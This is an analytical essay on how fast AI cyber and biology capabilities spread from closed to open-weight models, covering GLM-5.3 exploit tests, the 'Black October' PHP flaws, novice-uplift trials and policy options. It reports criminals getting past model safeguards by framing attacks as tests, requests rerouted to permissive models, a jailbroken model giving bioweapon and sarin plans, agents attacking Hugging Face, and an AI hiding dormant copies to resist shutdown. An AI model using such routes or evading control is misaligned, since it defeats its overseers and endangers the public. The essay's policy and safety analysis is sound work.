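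Anthropic had an incentive to find GLM-5.3 dangerous because it competes with Z.ai, has filed to go public, and had predicted in April that this would happen. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own report, cites a separate assessment by CAISI, which had reached similar conclusions twelve days earlier. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the US frontier across its cyber tests. Four months before GLM-5.3's August launch was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

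On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The rating agrees with Z.ai's own claim about the improvement, but it does not compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview.

Other measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would place it nearer the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own results also show a large gap between GLM-5.3 and the newer Claude Mythos 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives ExploitBench scores of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. These scores are far higher than Anthropic's 12 and 14 per cent, probably because they give credit for partial progress. Epoch AI describes this as a ladder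 of 16 steps for each flaw. On another test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, at 84.5 per cent to 83.8. That result is weak evidence of their relative strength, because Epoch AI suspects that leading models have already reached the highest score the test allows. Z.ai concedes that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

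The security research firm Irregular tested longer attacks, in which a model must break into a simulated network and carry out a series of steps that depend on one another. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The gap is large enough to matter even though the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

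In Irregular's tests of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code reconstructed from memory in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the firm examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. This casts doubt on some of the successes, because a model that has memorised an old flaw or its repair may be much worse at finding a new one.

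Memorization cannot explain all of GLM-5.3's results, because Anthropic's researchers used the model to find previously unknown flaws in a browser. The model worked for about a day and combined the flaws into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher overseeing it spent less than an hour on the work but was a specialist, so the result is better evidence that AI saves experts time than that it lets novices build such exploits.

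L had therefore ended by late August for building exploits from known flaws, at least in some software, but it may have continued for long attacks on whole networks. Attackers could also remove the safeguards from the published weights, but they still needed somewhere to run the model. Saxe estimated in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 could run privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips. A well-funded criminal group could probably manage that, but most individuals could not.

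### What defenders repaired in the meantime

Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of simulated attacks on its systems in under three weeks.

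Part of the rise may come from higher spending, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had used them as heavily. The maintainers of curl had already checked their code with several AI tools before they got results from Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. For a program as well tested as curl, most of the work of finding flaws was finished before April, so A was close to zero.

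Most open-source projects were less prepared. By mid-June, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of them and estimated that 6,202 of the 23,019 possible flaws it found were serious, according to the Atlantic Council. Maintainers in 281 projects had by then repaired 97 (6 per cent) of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. By 2 November, the repaired share had risen to 12 per cent.

GLM-5.3 became downloadable on 28 August, and no count of reported and repaired flaws has been published for that day. If reports and repairs both grew steadily between mid-June and November, maintainers had repaired about 380 of some 3,400 reported flaws by the release date. Roughly 3,000 reports were still waiting, though not all of them described real flaws. The reports were private, so an attacker with GLM-5.3 would have had to find the same flaws independently. Nobody has published how many of them the model can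 find.

In March, before the reports arrived, seven AI and software companies and divisions gave $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers cope with AI-generated reports. That was not much money. Spread over Anthropic's 6,202 suspected serious flaws alone, it comes to about $2,000 per flaw. According to the Atlantic Council, having Mythos Preview turn one recently disclosed flaw into a working exploit costs almost the same amount.

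Z.ai presented its model as a help to defenders. It lists 2,436 flaws that its models found in 269 open-source projects and offers to scan other projects' code. The journalists Baptista and Chen describe the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted programme, because Z.ai wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have such tools too. Wider access would shorten A for people outside Glasswing who can fix the flaws they find, but it also adds another source of reports for maintainers who already have hundreds unread.

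### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. It gave the model details of a Firefox version and access to the public code changes made since that version's release. The model identified the security fixes and used them to build an attack on users who had not yet received the update. Visiting a prepared web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer.

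The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*, a Russian report on the experiment. If a repair becomes visible six days before Mozilla's next weekly release, an attacker working at that speed has four to five and a half days to use the exploit before the release.

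The six successes are weaker evidence than they look, because they all depended on the same unpublished flaw. Each attack also had to escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, and GLM-5.3 found the same way out each time. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, released on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, and that single fix may have protected users from all six attacks. It is unknown whether the model could have attacked a seventh release without that flaw.

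Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome, nearly 17 times the cost of all six Firefox exploits, and failed. This is the best public evidence that one widely used program was ready for GLM-5.3, though a better model or a larger budget might still succeed.

An older copy of Chrome was much easier to attack. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined them into a working exploit for $20.40. The model worked for eight hours, and a researcher spent 20 minutes on the task. The two experiments used different models and methods, so their costs are not directly comparable. The results suggest that much of Chrome's protection depends on users installing the latest security updates, which leaves a hospital with old browsers far more exposed than Google's own staff.

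### October 2026

On 20 October, the maintainers of the programming language PHP announced that the next day they would fix two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over the server behind a website. PHP runs on about 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language can be identified, according to the Center for AI Safety.

The security firm Calif and Google's security company Wiz found them with closed models, Calif using OpenAI's and Wiz using Google's, according to the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never got one to work. According to Mother Jones, they succeeded in August with the help of new models. A public fix took about two more months, and every website then had to install it.

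Secrecy about a flaw in PHP failed before the official repair was ready. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team had heard from one of the researchers that something was wrong with PHP. The team found the same flaw that night using a frontier model and a very simple instruction. Lorenc later released repaired versions early and apologised for the strain this put on PHP's maintainers. The details were public more than six hours before the planned release. Amazon reported that attackers had been using the flaw since 17 October, at least four days before anyone could install an official repair.

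The US National Security Agency told organisations to install the repair immediately or take their systems offline, and governments in Europe and Canada shut down some websites while they installed it. The Internet Archive also went offline. Its staff used Claude to write repairs for their old versions of PHP, tested the repairs with simulated attacks run by models on their own machines, and had the site working again within about a day. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions.

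Old software made the repair harder to spread. Mowshowitz cites an analysis of 7.2 million PHP websites. Of those that revealed their version, 46.1 per cent used one that PHP no longer supported. The maintainers produced limited repairs for three of the older versions, but operators of websites on anything older had to write their own repair, upgrade or close the site.

Several other events led security specialists to call the month "Black October". GitLab, a service for storing and building software, fixed a flaw of the highest possible severity. Microsoft released its largest update so far, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude. It fixed nearly 1,100 more in November.

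Reports of attacks using AI also multiplied. Reuters reported on 19 October that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described a hacker whose AI tool, ARTEX, automated attacks on hundreds of organisations. Another group attacked 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company. The group got past some of the models' safeguards by presenting the attacks as a harmless test.

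| Event in 2026 | Models involved | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP flaws | OpenAI's and Google's | Closed |
| Repair of the Internet Archive's PHP | Claude; models on the Archive's own machines | Closed; probably open |
| Attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions | Anthropic's, Moonshot's and those of Musk's company | Mixed |
| Attacks on more than 100 companies | Not named by the Center for AI Safety | Unknown |
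| Attacks with ARTEX | Not named by the Center for AI Safety | Unknown |
| Epoch AI's Firefox experiment | GLM-5.3 | Open |

None of the reports of real attacks in the table mentions GLM-5.3. Criminals may still have used it, since running it on their own servers leaves no records with its developer. But the evidence does not show that its release caused the events of October. Even if Z.ai had kept the weights private, the same closed models would have found the PHP flaws, and the fix would have shown attackers where to look.

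Some of October's alarm rested on even weaker evidence. Attackers disrupted refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, and many people suspected they had used AI, but no one publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security company Claroty showed that AI could help them build exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes. This makes the suspicion plausible but doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

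### Was the delay long enough?

People who think the buffer was too short can point to the roughly 3,000 reported flaws without a known repair, and to a browser that GLM-5.3 could attack every week for six weeks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that repairing PHP had been a slow, manual process that would not work for the number of flaws still to come. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, told security managers on 22 October that they would have to hold on for about 18 months. Taken literally, that means the dangerous period would end two years after Mythos Preview was announced, which is about five times the length of the buffer. But Clinton made the remark on social media and gave no calculation for it.

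The strongest part of this case concerns defenders who cannot repair their own software. Google could update Chrome during the 143-day delay and then send the update to its users. A small charity running an unsupported version of PHP could do very little in that time, because nobody had told it about the flaw. F + L was not the relevant sum for the charity, since its work could begin only when the repair came out.

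The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the delay mattered that much. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks and accelerated existing trouble, but not caused a sudden collapse. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month when he wrote this, and he saw little evidence of the disaster that others had predicted. For example, Chmura (2026) had warned in April, in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure over the following months.

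In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the PHP flaws, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe. He still saw a large difference between technology companies working very hard and public infrastructure failing, and he noted that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit the prepared web page.

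The limited damage could mean that Mythos Preview was never as dangerous as Anthropic feared, so an open release in April would have done little harm. It could also mean that defenders used the 143 days well, which is why GLM-5.3 did little harm in September. Chrome's and Firefox's developers had already had months with better models, so Lambert's evidence cannot show what would have happened without that time. A few weeks of limited damage is also a short test, because victims may discover a break-in long after it happened.

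Saxe objects to the emphasis on denying access. Writing in June, soon after the release of GLM-5.2 and while the US government was restricting Anthropic's models, he argued that closed models are a poor tool for criminals because the developer keeps records of what they ask. Investigators can use these records to learn the criminals' methods and targets. Criminals avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on a private server. He saw little sense in keeping Mythos Preview from defenders when attackers had just obtained a capable model that nobody could monitor. He wants policy to focus on getting AI to defenders faster, even if some attackers then gain access to the closed models too.

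The events after June support part of this argument. The closed models were the most useful for defense in the PHP case, and Lorenc's team needed only one night with one of them. Groups outside Glasswing, such as the Internet Archive, were able to use AI in an emergency. But the attacks in Latin America show that the fear of being recorded does not deter all criminals from using closed models. Wider access would probably have led to more such attacks as well as more repairs.

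Saxe also argued that defenders were repairing flaws found by frontier models far faster than attackers were exploiting new ones. That may have been true in June, when attackers had exploited few of them, but it is less reassuring given that only 97 repairs had been made by then. The next model could still find the unrepaired flaws. Restricting public access to a model is also compatible with faster adoption by defenders. Glasswing kept Mythos Preview from the public while giving it to defenders, so the better criticism of the programme is that it admitted too few defenders.

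### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An experiment could tell the first two readings apart better than any count of attacks. Epoch AI or a government institute could run GLM-5.3, with a fixed budget, against the versions of 100 common programs that people were using on 7 April, then repeat the test on the versions in use on 28 August, including old ones still running in hospitals and small companies.

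| GLM-5.3 against the April versions | GLM-5.3 against the August versions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often succeeds | Rarely succeeds | Defenders made good use of the delay |
| Often succeeds | Often succeeds | The delay was too short |
| Rarely succeeds | Rarely succeeds | These programs did not need the delay |

Suppose the model can break into 40 of the 100 programs in their April versions and 30 in their August versions. That would mean defenders closed a quarter of the openings during the buffer. If it can break into only 5 of the August versions, they closed seven-eighths. The share would probably differ between browsers, web servers and medical equipment, so the testers should report each group separately. They would also have to leave out flaws whose repairs GLM-5.3 might have seen in training, since Irregular found that it often relies on remembered code.

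To test Saxe's view, investigators would need to know which models criminals use. AI companies could publish how many accounts they ban for hacking, and victims could share the tools they find after a break-in. If abuse of closed models fell after June while AI-assisted attacks increased, criminals probably moved to open-weight models, as he predicted. If most attackers kept using closed models, the developers of those models would have more power to prevent misuse than he assumes, perhaps through better monitoring.

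Comparing Glasswing's members with similar organisations outside it would help measure the value of early access. Suppose successful attacks rose from 10 to 12 per 1,000 members between the spring and the autumn, and from 10 to 20 per 1,000 outsiders. Early access might then have prevented about 8 attacks per 1,000 members. Members are richer and have larger security teams, which could explain part of the difference. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because every outsider who installs a patch from Microsoft or Google also gains from the programme.

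## When defences take longer than diffusion

A website owner with a supported version of PHP could close October's flaws by installing a repair. Nobody can do the same for a new disease, because vaccines and drugs take much longer than a capability takes to spread. The shortfall, S, is the time during which attackers have a capability and defenders are not ready:

**S = A − (F + L)**

Suppose experts forecast a year ahead that models will help people make dangerous viruses (F = 12 months), and an open-weight model follows the first closed one six months later (L = 6). A broad antiviral drug that takes five years to develop (A = 60) would arrive 42 months after the open-weight model.

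Delays in building defences are also worse in biology than in cybersecurity. Each break-in to a computer network harms mainly its own victims, so half-finished defences still prevent much of the damage. With a contagious pathogen, one successful attack may be enough to cause widespread harm. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 20 attempts and q = 5 per cent, that chance is 64 per cent, and halving q only lowers it to 40 per cent.

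Twenty attempts would be a lot, however. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Those who want to kill on a large scale rarely have the expertise, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will supply it.

### What trials with novices found

The largest laboratory test of that fear took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to practise the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a common research tool that is not known to cause disease. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and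 OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group or told them which materials to use.

The main measure was whether people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI may have helped people grow cells, which 68.8 per cent did with it and 55.3 per cent did without it. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

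Nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

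AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. About 90 per cent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

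Both studies used models from about the same period, so better models can't explain the difference between their results. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which supports this explanation.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 before touching any equipment. The original count showed that 56 of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials had chosen correctly, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

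The success rate in the laboratory could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). At that rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded if all had chosen correctly. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

### What the trials can't show about newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This makes a larger effect plausible, but novices with correct advice may still fail to produce a virus, and no published laboratory trial has tested novices with the newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

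*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, because more than half the people without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But fewer than one in ten finished the whole sequence, with or without AI, so inexperience was still an obstacle.

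Laboratory trials are also too slow to give much warning. METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff helped with this trial, reports that it took a team of four more than a year. The results came out almost six months after the last session. If open-weight models follow closed ones as quickly in biology as AISI found in cybersecurity, anyone may be able to download a comparable model by the time such a trial is published. Written tests are faster, but many no longer distinguish between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real attacks.

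*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI could help people with basic university training in biology more than it helps novices, because those with training ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company could not say that any of the scientists meant harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

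In one of these cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on bird flu. Singh (2026) notes in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that Anthropic's classifiers had kept the researcher from using its better models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The case is evidence that specialists find even second-rate models useful, but not of a weapons programme, since the same research can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain.

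### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Because further training can undo a model's refusals, developers may do better removing dangerous text before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this method on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers filtered out text related to biological threats, trained the models from scratch, and then tried to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier safeguards, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects.

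The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found by a search tool. An attacker would therefore need access to the right documents, which is a higher barrier for a novice than for a virologist. The models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, and a larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the rest of biology. The researchers call for tests on bigger models and suggest combining filtering with other safeguards.

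Later work on models that learn from DNA sequences is less encouraging. Scientists have used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the published model on such viruses and weakly recovered some of the missing ability, with the model doing only slightly better than chance on one important task. But this retraining was possible because the excluded data were available elsewhere.

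Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity. The dangerous parts of virology are a small, specialised share of a model's training data, and most users would not need them. Vaccine researchers and other specialists would, so they would need vetted access to an unfiltered model. Building an exploit draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing software, so a developer could hardly remove one without damaging the other. Filtering lengthens L only if every developer of a comparable open-weight model does it.

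### Delaying publication, alone or by agreement

A developer can also hold back a model's weights while specialists test it. Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 would cover about 1 per cent of the 42-month shortfall in the example above. Toner thinks many people would accept a delay of a year or two, but that would still leave a shortfall of at least 18 months.

The same one-year delay could be enough for DNA screening. If governments could make screening compulsory and enforce it within 24 months, the shortfall would be only six months. The case for delay is therefore much better when it gives officials enough time to finish a measure. They could use the time for screening and respirators while the drug was still years away.

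The benefits lost through delay are hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* cites a projection that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run, but notes that there is little evidence on open-weight models in particular.

Since one developer's delay does not bind the others, a longer one would need an agreement between the United States and China, where most of the developers that determine L are based. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays published by the Brookings Institution, proposes three kinds of cooperation:

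- common safety guidelines, so that criminals can't simply switch to the country with the less restrictive models;
- shared information about people who have tried to misuse AI;
- an emergency channel, which could help if a terrorist group made its attack look like the other country's work.

People already switch between models in this way. Singh describes an online platform that gave users in restricted regions access to Claude and, when Claude refused a request, automatically passed it to more permissive models. One such request, linked to a military research institute, was about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back with new identities.

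Chan's guidelines would make this harder for hosted models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights, so the guidelines would do little about those unless the two countries also agreed on what not to publish. Qi Haotian, who took part in the same dialogue for the Chinese side, prefers small, specific steps and opposes broad limits on the spread of capabilities, because such limits could hold back poorer countries. The American analyst Michael O'Hanlon adds that computers and biological laboratories are much harder to inspect than nuclear plants. Given these constraints, sharing information about dangerous users seems achievable, but jointly delaying open-weight models would be a far larger step.

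### Caps on training compute and a slower frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, went much further in a draft treaty of November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times that much compute. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

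As algorithms improve, a fixed compute cap allows ever more capable models, so the parties would have to lower it. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor e each year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ operations must fall to 10²⁴/eᵗ after t years to keep that capability out of reach. Sixteen H100s, a group too small to need monitoring, perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year at 40 per cent of their top speed. The cap would fall to that level after about 18 months if e = 3, and after about 11 months if e = 6. Those chips could then break the cap within a year of running.

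MIRI would also ban research that makes training more efficient, which would keep e close to 1. Inspectors would then have to monitor research as well as data centres. The treaty would end frontier development as companies now practise it, and MIRI accepts that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. The treaty also wouldn't recall weights people have already downloaded, so it would have to come into force before the dangerous capability spread.

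Slowing the frontier is a milder option. If a forecast stays the same but the capability appears later, F gets longer. But F + L, the time until everyone has the capability, grows only if the followers slow down too. Suppose a closed model would gain a capability in month 6 and an open-weight one in month 14. If only the leading developer slows down and its model arrives in month 12, F rises from 6 months to 12 while L falls from 8 to 2. The buffer is still 14 months, but defenders have six fewer months to work with the better model.

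The leading developer's restraint helps more if followers depend on that developer, for instance because they train on its models' answers. Otherwise, a slowdown has to include the developers of open-weight models. A slowdown also delays everything else better models could do, including medical research.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They accepted that such models carry "real and distinct risks", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But they argued that openness lets more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and a few days later Amodei disputed the claim that open-weight models make it easier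 to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The companies' argument about defenders is good in cybersecurity, as Hugging Face's reliance on an open-weight model in July suggests. It is weaker in biology, because a hospital would still lack a vaccine even if it downloaded a model as good as the attacker's.

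Some evidence supports Amodei. CBS News reports that the AI security company Mindgard took a week to get past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which then offered plans for biological attacks and instructions for making sarin. The hosting site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. However, Mindgard sells protection against attempts to bypass safeguards, and a model that answers may be wrong. Participants in the laboratory trial had models with their safety classifiers switched off, and many still got bad advice.

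So far, the companies have had more success with governments. The White House's August framework for reviewing new models leaves out open-weight ones, and the American export rule of November covers chips but not weights. Britain has funded defences, including £165 million for biosecurity. None of these measures lets officials delay the publication of a model found dangerous in a laboratory trial.

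### What prolonged denial costs

If Toner's uranium comparison holds, controls on a fixed capability will become more intrusive and less effective each year. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how this could lead governments to restrict open-weight models first, then access to capable hosted ones, and perhaps eventually to license AI research or limit where researchers can travel. They ask supporters of strict controls to say in advance where they would stop.

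Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts on harm that is only expected, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification needs to be. A long ban on publishing model weights would have at least the first two. Voluntary commitments by AI companies to have their models evaluated before release are much less extraordinary by these criteria, and Kapoor and Narayanan think such commitments could give defenders more time.

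They also recall that in the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption, wanted a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on the technology. The example is a fair warning that a ban can destroy benefits. But encryption at worst helped criminals hide, whereas an engineered pathogen could kill millions of people before they had a chance to adapt.

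This difference is the core of the case for a costly delay. Let p be the monthly chance that someone uses the capability for a catastrophic attack while defences are unfinished, k the share of that risk the restriction really prevents, D the damage, and c the monthly cost of the restriction, including lost research and lost freedom. Another month of delay is worth its cost if

**k × p × D > c**

Suppose that p, the monthly probability of an attack without the restriction, is 1 in 10,000, that an attack would kill 10 million people and that the restriction halves the risk. Each month of delay then saves an expected 500 lives. The restriction could cost a great deal and still be worthwhile, unless it held up medical research that would save as many people.

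The inequality also shows why such a delay should end. Once DNA screening and stocks of respirators have reduced p by 90%, the same month of delay saves only 50 lives. k also falls as more developers can build the capability, and c rises as inspectors have to watch more people. The weakness of the argument is that nobody knows p. Attacks have been so rare, and the trials so inconclusive, that a reasonable person could put it a hundred times higher or lower.

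Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for a while, and she admits that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard. For example, someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, she is pessimistic about how society would fare. She still thinks that effort put into using the buffer will achieve more than effort put into restricting access. That is easier to accept for cyberattacks than for pathogens, where a defence may be years away however hard people work.

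### AI systems that escape control

Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. The timing is different too. Misuse by criminals becomes widespread when a capability is diffused, but a system that acts against its developer's wishes can do so as soon as it exists, on the developer's own computers. L then adds nothing to the buffer, and defences are ready in time only if

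**F ≥ A**

Vetting users and withholding weights do not help if the danger comes from the model itself. The July attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own agents, not from criminals who had obtained a model. Protection against theft might help a little, because some of the same barriers could stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that resilience also helps here. He considers incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity, and at a global scale also factories and robots, so people can contain it by cutting these off. Some incidents could be accidental, for instance when many AI agents interact faster than people can supervise them. For these, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.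 An AI system that deliberately resists would require a planned series of stronger measures, up to shutting down power grids.

Officials may hesitate to order a shutdown that would stop hospitals and food deliveries. Gruetzemacher therefore wants societies to prepare for a shutdown by keeping reserves of food and medicine and backup power. He also wants physical controls that no software can override, such as switches that let people turn off a power station by hand. These measures could make it possible to contain some incidents that otherwise could not be contained, though the harm would still be serious.

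Much of this overlaps with preparation for misuse. A hospital that can run for a week without the internet is better off whether criminals, an AI system or its own government cut the connection. But the July attack, which Hugging Face could investigate with a model on its own machines, was far milder than the incidents Gruetzemacher has in mind, and nobody has tested his measures against an AI system trying to evade them. He warns that such a system might hide dormant copies of itself and restart once people restore the power.
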